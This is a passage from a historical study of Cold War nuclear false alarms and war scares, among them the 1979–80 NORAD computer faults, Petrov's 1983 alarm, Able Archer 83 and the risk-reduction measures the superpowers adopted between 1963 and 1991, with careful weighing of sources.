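On 28 May 1980, displays at SAC and the reserve command post briefly showed different numbers of nonexistent missiles. The error drew little attention outside the system until it recurred on a larger scale six days later. The sequence below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology from July 1980. Times are Washington time on 3 June.

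| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:26 a.m. | SAC's screens show two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. NORAD has no sign of any. |
| 2:27 a.m. | SAC sounds the alarm. Crews run to their bombers and tankers and start the engines. They later shut them down but stay on board. |
| 2:39 a.m. | After further false indications at SAC and the Pentagon, the Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference. |
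| 2:51 a.m. | He convenes a threat assessment conference. The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 2:57 a.m. | He ends the conference. SAC ends its alert a minute later. |

The president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off. By then the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior officer told the crew to hold, according to a fact sheet that Carter read two days later and that is now at the National Security Archive.

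All four posts had already decided that the data were false when the duty officer moved up to a threat assessment conference. He convened this larger conference to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew the alarm was false. But such a conference automatically set other precautions in motion, including the launch of an aircraft that stayed in the air over the Pacific for several hours.

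The fault was in a computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so routine checks became reports of 2, 200 or 2,000 missiles. Officers quickly recognized the warnings as false because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and each post was seeing a different attack. NORAD's own staff had no display of what their computer was sending out.

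On 6 June engineers ran the computers in the same arrangement to find the error, and it happened again. Hart and Goldwater put the new alarm at 3:38 p.m., while NORAD's chronology puts it at 3:49. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980) reports that some bomber crews started their engines again but the president's aircraft did not move. The duty officers were quicker this time, convening a missile display conference at 3:51. NORAD reported no threat at 3:52, and the conference ended a minute later. Brown later wrote to Carter that the engineers had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

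Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June, because people had corrected the machines' errors. But there had been an air of confusion after the officers decided that the data were false, and the senators wondered whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack that followed false data. This is Schelling's problem of the radar operator and the seagull, since each false alarm that officers learn to dismiss makes it a little easier for them to dismiss a real one.

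### Brzezinski's telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms appears in the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes it in full. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife because he assumed everyone would soon be dead. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

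Gates dated the call to 9 November 1979, but that day's alarm began mid-morning in Washington. UPI (2019) reconciled the two by moving the alarm to 3 a.m. Kimball (2019) instead dated the call to 3 June 1980, while a reprint of the same article, Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), kept the November date.

June is the better guess for the date of Odom's calls to Brzezinski. The alarm of 3 June came in the early morning, and a chip that turned zeros into 2s could have produced the number 2,200, though not 250. But the notes released in 2020 include Odom's comment on the conference call of 3 June: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". He seems to be telling a chief who had slept through the alarm. If Odom had phoned Brzezinski three times, the last time to say that the alarm was false, he would hardly have needed to tell him about the conference call.

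Brzezinski may have merged several real events in his memory, including Odom's own call at four in the morning the previous October, or Odom's note may leave something out. The story first appeared in print secondhand, some sixteen years later, and no document released so far supports it. It should not count as evidence that an American president came within a minute of having to decide on retaliation.

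### Petrov, 26 September 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Relations between the superpowers were at their worst in years. Just after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites, south of Moscow, when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more.

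Petrov told army headquarters that the alarm was false. He later said that he doubted Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust a system that had only recently entered service. The ground radars had also detected nothing, though this meant little at first, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. He admitted that he had not been certain. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that the satellite's designers had not allowed for.

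Petrov is often described as the man who saved the world. A more sceptical reading is that the General Staff accepted his report at once because it was not expecting an attack, and would have been slow to believe the satellites whatever he had told it. Some evidence supports this. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, quotes Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, telling the head of the East German secret police in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war "but it is not willing to start a war". But Andropov's KGB was by then running RYaN, a project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

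Without the General Staff's records of that night, nobody can establish whether the Soviet Union would have launched missiles if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. He would not have launched anything himself, and his superiors would have had some minutes to see whether the radars confirmed his report. His judgement spared them those minutes, which is a real achievement, but it is far from proof that they would have fired.

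### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified neighbouring governments weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. The rocket was larger than earlier ones, and on radar it resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Russian planners had long feared that an attack might open with a single missile, exploded high in the atmosphere to blind their radars. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who consulted his military chiefs while the radars followed the rocket out to sea, away from Russia. The next day he announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

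In *War Scare* (1999), Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA officer, described the 1995 Norwegian rocket alert as the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Sceptics answer that the Cold War was over, that a single rocket was a poor reason to expect an attack, and that the nuclear briefcase let Yeltsin talk to his commanders without committing him to anything. Yeltsin was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to look vigilant. No evidence has emerged that he or his generals came close to ordering a launch.

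The sceptics have the better case on how close Russia came to firing. Even so, if Yeltsin was telling the truth, the Norwegian alarm reached a higher level than any American alarm of 1979 or 1980, none of which led to a missile attack conference. It got that far because a message was lost, even though relations were good that year.

### What an alarm is worth

How much an alarm should worry a leader depends on how likely an attack seemed before it sounded. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much. Suppose that a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, which might describe an ordinary night, then the chance that an alarm is real is

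(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. The sensor is very good, but attacks are so rare that nearly all of its alarms are false.

Now suppose there is a crisis and the chance of attack is 1 in 100. In 10,000 such situations there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10 false alarms in the 9,900 situations without an attack. About 91% of alarms (99 of 109) would therefore be real. The sensor is as accurate as before, and only the prior expectation of attack has changed.

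A second sensor helps a great deal if its failures are independent of the first's. Suppose one of the same quality detects nothing during the crisis. It would miss about 1 of the 99 real attacks and correctly detect nothing in nearly all of the 10 false alarms, so the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 11, or 9%. On an ordinary night, the same reading would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000.

Officers reasoned roughly this way in 1979 and 1980, when they checked NORAD's displays against the satellites and radars. The calculation works only if the sensors are independent. If two such sensors report an attack on an ordinary night, the chance that it is real rises from 1% to about 91%. On 9 November four command posts saw the same attack because one computer had sent it to all of them, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single alarm. A radar's failure to detect a missile is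 also no evidence against an attack if the radar could not yet have seen one, as in Petrov's case.

The assumption of reliable warning fails for the machines, which clearly could not distinguish an attack from a false alarm on their own. In each of these cases, duty officers or their superiors reached the right answer within minutes. But even in 1983, when relations were worst, no confrontation made an attack seem likely that night, so scepticism was easy to justify and nearly always correct. It would have been much harder to justify in a crisis. The closest case to a test under those conditions is the Tampa report of 1962, which nobody disproved in time.

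The United States could avoid this problem by building the survivable force that Wohlstetter and Schelling had recommended, and it did. Wright points out that even if an attack had destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles in 2015, the submarines would still have carried about 1,050 warheads. A president with that many weapons at sea can wait to see whether anything explodes. The launch option that Odom opposed in 1979 gives up this advantage, because missiles launched before the enemy's warheads land must be launched on the basis of a warning alone.

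## Able Archer 83 and the dispute over a Soviet war scare

Early-warning radars and satellites detect missiles only after launch, so a government that fears a surprise attack also watches the other side's bases, headquarters and exercises. Exercises are hard to interpret because rehearsing for nuclear war looks much like preparing for one. In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO rehearsed for nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some historians believe Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, while others believe the leaders hardly noticed it.

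### The exercise

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff exchange orders and reports without moving troops. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of exercises that did involve troops. In NATO's fictional scenario for 1983, as Miles describes it, proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen led to Soviet invasions of Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November the Soviet army crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. From 7 to 11 November, NATO staff practised the steps for using nuclear weapons, first against East European cities and then, when the imaginary advance continued, in an all-out attack.

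A British intelligence summary of March 1984, which the National Security Archive (2025) has reprinted, dates the whole exercise to 2–11 November and reports that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces began the exercise at General Alert, the highest alert stage. In 1983 messages moved them up from normal readiness one stage at a time, as NATO would move its real forces before a war.

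*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists other features that might have worried an observer. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Officers several times mistakenly called B-52 flights "strikes". Earlier in Autumn Forge, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. However, the White House knew that Moscow was on edge, and the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice-President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

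Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 and announced a missile defence programme two weeks later. In October American troops invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada after a communist coup. The United States was also about to put Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet officials said these could reach Moscow. Andropov, the Soviet leader, was gravely ill and governing from his sickbed. In June he had told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war might come through miscalculation rather than evil intent.

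### The first American assessment

In December 1983 CIA analysts wrote that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and expected no confrontation soon, according to the National Security Archive. The American intelligence agencies reached the same view in a joint estimate in May 1984, written by Fritz Ermarth, their senior analyst for the Soviet Union. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders perceived no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been "somewhat greater than usual", but only selected air units had raised their readiness, which the analysts took as proof that Moscow had not thought an attack possible. Ermarth later said that the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans". A second estimate in August repeated the judgement in almost the same words.

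The analysts were more certain than their work justified. They admitted they had not been able to examine in detail how Soviet officers might have interpreted NATO's recent exercises. They also did not say what precautions they would have expected from a frightened government, so it is hard to see why they took a limited alert as evidence that the Soviet government was not afraid.

British officials had warned Washington about the Soviet reaction, but some Americans suspected them of using the subject to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles. Jones and colleagues found that the version of the estimate prepared for NATO allies left out Able Archer, so it gave the countries that had taken part in the exercise no information about the Soviet reaction to it. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, expressed more concern in a memorandum to Reagan that described "a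 rather stunning array of indicators". Reagan, who was already moving towards a more conciliatory policy, called the events "really scary".

### Gordievsky and RYaN

Much of the British concern came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He escaped to Britain in 1985, and his story became public in 1988 in a book on Soviet defectors by the journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd. Gordievsky gave more detail in a 1990 history of the KGB that he wrote with Christopher Andrew. He recalled that on 8 or 9 November 1983 Moscow had sent its stations an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases. He concluded that KGB headquarters feared the countdown to nuclear war might have begun.

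He traced this fear to RYaN, a project named after the Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov had run the KGB until 1982 and had made the early detection of an attack its main task. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent some foreign stations a list of signs to look for. Over the years, the project's planners considered indicators such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, changes to blood banks, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock.

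The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) explains that the stations had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed that an attack was imminent, but they sent alarming material because headquarters wanted it. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. Gordievsky thought that some of these reports had increased the fear in Moscow.

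This made RYaN a worse warning system than a faulty radar, because the London officers passed on signs they did not believe, while a radar operator who mistakes a seagull for a bomber at least believes his report. If other stations did the same, their reports were no more independent of each other than the screens at the four American command posts in November 1979.

Gordievsky could describe what Moscow asked of its London station, but he was not in a position to know what the Politburo or the General Staff thought. He told his British and American questioners that he had never believed in the threat, and that the RYaN campaign might have been a ploy in Soviet internal politics.

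### Perroots's memorandum and the 1990 report

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe in 1983 and later ran the Defense Intelligence Agency. In January 1989, just before he retired, he wrote a memorandum on the Soviet response to Able Archer, including information that Gordievsky did not have. The State Department's historians printed the memorandum in 2021 in an *Editorial Note* to the official record of Reagan's Soviet policy.

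On the morning of 5 November 1983, Perroots read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of 2 November, with one squadron in each regiment armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied everywhere, at least 108 aircraft were involved. A squadron at Neuruppin had asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading weapons they had never carried before and that the aircraft were therefore being armed for war.

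General Billy Minter, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, asked whether he should raise the alert of his own forces. Perroots advised him to wait, since the activity was probably a reaction to the exercise and there was too little evidence to justify a real alert. A second intercept report, which reached Perroots on 2 December, showed that the chief of the Soviet air forces had also put the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland on alert, with measures including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The Soviet air forces had also secretly stopped flying, and American warning staff took a week to notice, partly because the pause ran into a weekend and then the 7 November holiday for the Russian Revolution.

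Perroots wrote that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen both reports at the time. He remembered no particular tension in Europe that week. He thought that people who knew the exercise was harmless had found it hard to imagine a serious Soviet reaction.

Two officials replied for the CIA and the warning staff. They called the episode worrying but found nothing new in Perroots's memorandum that would change the earlier estimates, and a 1988 estimate had reached the same broad conclusions. They also noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone on such an alert. They suggested that domestic politics might explain some of the Soviet precautions, since Andropov may have promised the generals more money in return for their support, and an exaggerated threat would have helped him deliver it. But they accepted Perroots's point that another officer in his place might recommend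 an American alert, with serious consequences.

His memorandum also prompted a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, and the Board finished its top-secret report in February 1990. The Board added that Soviet crews had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and that Soviet aircraft had flown more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than in earlier years. It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some forces had been preparing to pre-empt a NATO attack or respond to one. But it found the depth of that worry "difficult to gauge" and noted that American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation.

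In the report's best-known sentence, the Board wrote that in 1983 the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Jones and colleagues, who published the report in October 2015 after a twelve-year effort to have it released, apply this sentence to Able Archer 83, but the Board was writing about the year as a whole and raised this only as a possibility.

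The Board mainly criticized the method behind the 1984 estimates. Analysts had chosen the most likely explanation and argued away the facts that did not fit. The Board wanted them to set out each serious possibility and weigh its probability against the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts put an 80% chance on propaganda and 20% on real fear. If wrongly dismissing propaganda would do 1 unit of harm and wrongly dismissing real fear would do 100, the expected harms are 0.8 and 20. A president should then take some precautions in case Soviet fear is real, even though he thinks it probably isn't. This criticism holds whichever explanation is right.

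### Fifteen pages removed

Historians could first read Perroots's memorandum when the official volume appeared in February 2021. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) announced the memorandum's publication. The Archive then asked the CIA for a copy of the original under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when the agency refused. A judge ruled that the CIA did not have to release the document because the agency had not been properly involved in the State Department's disclosure, and an appeals court agreed in 2024.

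The volume had disappeared from the State Department's website in 2022. It came back in January 2025 without the 15 pages that contained Perroots's memorandum, the CIA's reply and the historians' commentary. Nate Jones, who had pursued the request at the Archive and now worked for the *Washington Post*, noticed the gap and reported it in November 2025. In *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, Jones writes that a spokesperson told him the department had deleted the pages because of his lawsuit and "was not required to provide public notice". Neither court had ordered the department to remove anything. Jones and a colleague compared every other volume in the series with older copies and found no similar deletion.

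The National Security Archive put the pages back online the next day, so researchers have lost no evidence. The pages also include the CIA's calmer reply, so they do not prove a near-catastrophe, though their deletion may suggest otherwise. The historians wrote that the Soviet military had "unquestionably" reacted differently to this exercise, and that the reason "remains unclear". They also warned that later accounts tended to confuse the reaction to Able Archer with Moscow's wider talk of war over the new missiles.

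### The case against a war scare

Several historians, including Vojtech Mastny, Beatrice Heuser, Raymond Garthoff, Gordon Barrass and Mark Kramer, had doubted Gordievsky's story before 2020. Miles took their argument furthest, using records from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet archives.

Miles describes RYaN as a research project to have computers analyse intelligence, which the KGB housed in an institute rather than in an operational department. In early October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Officials were still arguing about what to measure, and did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, considered RYaN a burdensome waste of time. Miles concludes that no one in Moscow would have started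 a war on the basis of RYaN.

Miles's argument is convincing about the computer but less so about the reporting. The KGB had been demanding observations from its stations since February, whether or not it had a machine to process them. An analyst in Moscow could have read an alarming telegram from London and taken it to his superiors. But Miles has good evidence that professionals in several Warsaw Pact services distrusted the project, and Gordievsky himself later said that Soviet intelligence officers did too.

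The archives of the Soviet Union's allies contain no sign of alarm about the exercise. An East German military report described much of the scenario in advance and explained that the nuclear part reflected the purpose of the exercise, not NATO's view of the world situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that it was preparing for war. Soviet listeners monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and, according to an officer of the General Staff, believed they would recognise a real release order.

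Soviet leaders did not act as if they were in a crisis. The Politburo held an emergency session the day after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner in September, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters such as choosing members for the Supreme Soviet. On 24 November it discussed the economy and relations with East Germany, and decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to his sickbed. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise was never brought before the Politburo.

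Senior Soviet officers denied being afraid. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who had been first deputy chief of the General Staff, called Gordievsky's claims "self-serving falsifications" and said that the staff would not have shared such secrets with a KGB officer about to be posted to an embassy. General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension in 1983 but no "war scare". General Viktor Esin of the missile forces said that commanders knew they were watching an exercise. Some missile units did go on higher alert, but their officers were told it was because of the 7 November holiday.

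Miles argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, so commanders relaxed when a hidden attack would have been most likely. But the dates are less certain than this. Miles elsewhere dates the start of the nuclear phase to 7 November. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the Soviet air forces suspended flying until 10 November and withdrew the alert by 11 November, the day the exercise ended. Perroots recalled that photographs of armed Soviet fighters in East Germany led to an American warning on about 9 November, although the photographs may have been a little older. If the Board is right, the alert covered the nuclear phase and ended with it.

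### What each kind of evidence can show

The two sides of the dispute have mostly studied different things. American intelligence recorded what aircraft and weapons crews did in Poland and East Germany, while the Warsaw Pact archives preserve what officials wrote and the leadership discussed.

| Evidence | Shows | Does not show |
|---|---|---|
| American intercepts and photographs | Which air units armed, and roughly when | Why their commanders ordered it |
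| Gordievsky's account | What KGB headquarters asked of London | What the General Staff or Politburo believed |
| Politburo records | That the full Politburo did not treat the exercise as a crisis | What Andropov said to his marshals in private |
| East German and Czechoslovak files | That Soviet allies understood the exercise | What Soviet commanders kept from those allies |
| Later interviews | What senior officers remembered and would admit | What a local commander feared on the night |

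Miles writes that claims of a near-war in November 1983 depend, directly or indirectly, on Gordievsky. Most claims about panic in Moscow do, but the evidence for the alert does not. American intelligence intercepted the alert orders before Gordievsky defected, and Perroots stressed that Gordievsky had known nothing about them. Miles also published his article in the summer of 2020, half a year before historians could read Perroots's account of preparations to use nuclear weapons.

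Miles sees the alerts as ordinary counter-signals that reminded Washington the Soviet Union was ready, but this explanation also does not fit all the facts. The Board found that commanders had ordered many of the measures in secret to hide them from American intelligence, and the pause in flying went unnoticed for a week. Hidden measures could not have reminded Washington of Soviet readiness. They make more sense as precautions by commanders who doubted that an attack was coming but did not want their aircraft caught on the ground. Some of the activity may also have been practice, since the 4th Air Army had received a directive in October to shorten the time it needed to load nuclear weapons.

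Those who argue that the war scare was real can show that Soviet officers took precautions, and that in February 1984 a colonel complained in the General Staff's journal that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from real preparations for attack. But they have no document in which a Soviet leader considered striking first because of Able Archer. The archives remain largely closed, so the lack of such a document proves little, but the Politburo records for these weeks are open and contain nothing of the kind.

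### Pre-emption in Soviet plans

A precautionary alert is more dangerous if the war plan behind it rewards the side that strikes first. The National Security Archive has published a CIA study, based on the Warsaw Pact's secret writings, of how Pact officers thought a nuclear war would begin. The analysts found that Soviet planners expected the first massed strike to bring "a decisive, potentially war-winning advantage", and so were strongly biased towards pre-emption. The analysts also concluded that the Soviet Union had a doctrine of launch on warning, like the option Odom had opposed in Washington. The Pershing II gave Soviet planners another reason to strike first once NATO's use of nuclear weapons seemed imminent.

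In the Warsaw Pact's own war games, NATO always launched its attack from a large training exercise, before its forces were fully ready. Soviet war plans had long assumed that a pre-emptive Pact attack on NATO would start the same way, so Soviet officers expected NATO to do what they planned to do themselves. In January 1983 the Soviet armed forces added a readiness condition for a surprise attack already in progress, which commanders could declare from any level of alert.

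Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, took a different line in public. In an article of 22 September 1983, he wrote that "only suicides" would gamble on a first nuclear strike, since the defender would always keep enough weapons to do unacceptable damage, which is the theory of second-strike capability. He was attacking American policy and had an obvious motive for saying this, but the two positions are compatible. A general can think that starting a nuclear war is suicidal and still plan to strike first if he is sure the other side is about to. Schelling's model of surprise attack describes how fear can turn into war in this situation.

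RYaN may have had another purpose. According to the Board, the KGB's computer model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far behind that a preventive attack, launched to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, might be justified. Jones and colleagues report that the model contained 40,000 weighted factors and by 1984 put Soviet power at 45% of American power. American analysts described the program more mildly in 1988, as warning only that the United States had gained decisive superiority. If the computer did produce the 45% figure, nobody is known to have proposed acting on it.

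The Politburo would have had to take part in any decision to pre-empt, according to both Soviet doctrine and former missile officers. The Board was less reassured, because it thought that Andropov, who was seriously ill, was probably the only man who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons at a moment's notice. Nobody has shown that anyone asked him to do so.

### Whether Able Archer was a test

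The evidence indicates that Soviet air units in Poland and East Germany went on alert, with some nuclear weapons ready for use, and that American commanders did not know how far the alert went. It does not indicate that Soviet leaders came close to deciding on war. The assumption that each side reads the other's signals as intended failed locally on both sides. Some Soviet officers took precautions against an exercise that posed no threat, and American analysts mistook those precautions for routine activity or propaganda.

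Reviewing Miles's article in *Article Review 1024*, the political scientist Joseph Torigian (2021) agrees that Able Archer was not a crisis but warns against drawing comfort from it. He asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983 and how powerful a "match" the exercise was. If relations were less bad than they looked, or if the exercise was too familiar to frighten anyone, the absence of war is little evidence that nuclear deterrence would hold in a worse moment. Miles's own evidence supports both possibilities, since he shows that Andropov and Reagan kept talking behind the scenes and that Warsaw Pact officers had watched similar exercises every year. Torigian thinks Petrov's alarm may have been the better test, because a warning system reported missiles and the General Staff still did not believe it.

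Able Archer would have been a harder test if Perroots had advised Minter to raise the alert. American crews would have been arming real aircraft during a simulated alert, in view of Soviet units that had already armed theirs. The exercise had already reached State Orange, the NATO alert stage from which analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to begin, according to Gordievsky's reports.

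## The safeguards added after each scare, 1963–1991

Between 1963 and 1991 the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between their leaders, agreed on rules for ships, accidents and missile tests, and changed equipment that had failed. The link between a measure and the scare before it is often weak. Governments had planned some measures before the scare they seem to answer, and adopted others so long afterward that the connection is a guess.

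| Measure | Scare before it | Gap | Assumption it helps | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Cuba, October 1962 | 8 months | Signals read as sent | Documented for Washington, inferred for Moscow |
| Coded locks, June 1962 | None (Cuba came 4 months later) | – | Control of forces | Inferred for the later urgency only |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, September 1971 | Bomber crash in Greenland, January 1968 | Over 3 years | Control of forces, reliable warning | Inferred |
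| Incidents at sea agreement, May 1972 | Naval harassment in the 1960s | 4 years from the first proposal | Signals read as sent | Documented |
| Changes at warning centres, 1980 | Alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 | 4 to 11 months | Reliable warning | Documented |
| Reagan's speech, January 1984 | Able Archer, November 1983 | 9 weeks | Signals read as sent | Partly documented, disputed |
| Risk reduction centres, September 1987 | Scares of autumn 1983 | 4 years | Signals read as sent | Partly inferred |
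| Launch notification, May 1988 | Soviet missile exercise, March 1980 | 8 years | Reliable warning | Inferred |
| Bomber stand-down, September 1991 | Alarm of June 1980 | 11 years | Control of forces | None known |

### The hotline

During the missile crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some of their messages took many hours to arrive. On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed a direct line for emergencies. The two governments signed an agreement the following June, and the line opened on 30 August 1963.

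American officials said openly that the hotline was a response to the danger of misunderstanding in a crisis. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) quotes a June 1963 speech in which Kennedy hoped it would prevent "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings". The Soviet motive is less certain. Moscow accepted the proposal in April 1963, surprising officials in Washington, who attributed the decision to the Cuban crisis (Miller, 2020).

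According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history posted by the Federation of American Scientists, both governments had proposed better links between heads of state in the spring and summer of 1962, before the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet proposal was part of a general disarmament plan, and Moscow would not separate it. After the crisis that October, the Soviet government agreed to the hotline without the rest of the plan.

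The hotline connected teleprinters in the Pentagon and the Kremlin, not red telephones. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, each side wrote in its own language, and the other decoded and translated the text. A message took a few minutes to send. Rational deterrence theory assumes that signals are read as sent, and the hotline makes this more likely because a leader can explain an ambiguous move before his rival reacts to it.

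Leaders can also use a hotline to threaten each other. Washington and Moscow first used theirs in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. The American government used some of them to explain its fleet movements, but when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action unless Israel stopped fighting, President Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria to show determination. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he sent a hotline message in 1971 to keep up the pressure on Moscow. Leaders can share only what they know over the hotline, so it could not have helped with the submarine B-59.

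### Coded locks

On 6 June 1962, four months before the Cuban crisis, Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), came with a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Officials later called the locks permissive action links. A weapon fitted with one would not work until someone entered a number, which a distant headquarters could hold.

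Wiesner listed the dangers that a lock might guard against: a deranged individual, a breach of the legal requirement that Americans control the weapons, unauthorised use by American or allied troops, and seizure by an organised group or a foreign power. He thought existing precautions dealt with some of the risk from individuals. No available lock could stop a determined group that had captured a weapon, because that would need a device that destroyed the weapon if anyone tampered with it. But he expected the locks to deter troops from using weapons without permission during high tension or combat, a risk Khrushchev ran with his tactical weapons in Cuba.

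Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options, covering American as well as allied forces, at a cost of about $23 million. President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists an order of 22 March 1963 that gave the project the highest national priority. The Cuban crisis may have sped up the work, but this is an inference from the order's date. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on locks for the new long-range missiles until they had a feasibility study, according to the summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

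Locks do most to support the assumption that forces do only what leaders order, but they do not determine how much control leaders will keep. Wiesner pointed out that a president could give officers in the field the combinations to the locks and return to the old arrangement. Kennedy's order applied only to NATO, so it did not cover the nuclear air-to-air missiles on the fighters that took off from Alaska to meet Maultsby.

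### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969, gave the United States and the Soviet Union a place to discuss accidental war. The talks led to the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which the two governments signed on 30 September 1971. Each side promised to tell the other at once about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on its warning screens if they could create a risk of war. Each also promised notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

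The State Department's account of the negotiations mentions technical failure and human error in general, but no particular scare. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The promise to report accidents fits those crashes better than it fits the Cuban missile crisis, but any connection to them is an inference.

The promise about warning screens was weaker than it looked, because the side with the alarm decided whether it had created a risk. When Brezhnev complained to Carter about the alarm of November 1979, he relied on press reports. The promise about launches also left a gap. Soviet missiles fired from the Kuril Islands in March 1980 set off a threat assessment conference, but the agreement probably did not require any notice of them because they landed in Kamchatka.

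The link between danger and remedy is much clearer at sea. Through the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft of both navies flew threateningly close. According to FAS, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* partly credits the agreement to keeping politicians out of the talks. Naval staffs settled the whole text in two nine-day sessions. John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

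The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required American and Soviet captains to stay out of the other navy's formations and to keep their distance when spying on its ships. It also banned mock attacks and shining searchlights on another ship's bridge. These rules might have prevented the searchlight scare that Arkhipov described on B-59, though the negotiators cannot have had that incident in mind, since the Americans did not learn of it for another twenty years or more. The rules worked well enough that eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists them.

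### Repairs at the warning centres

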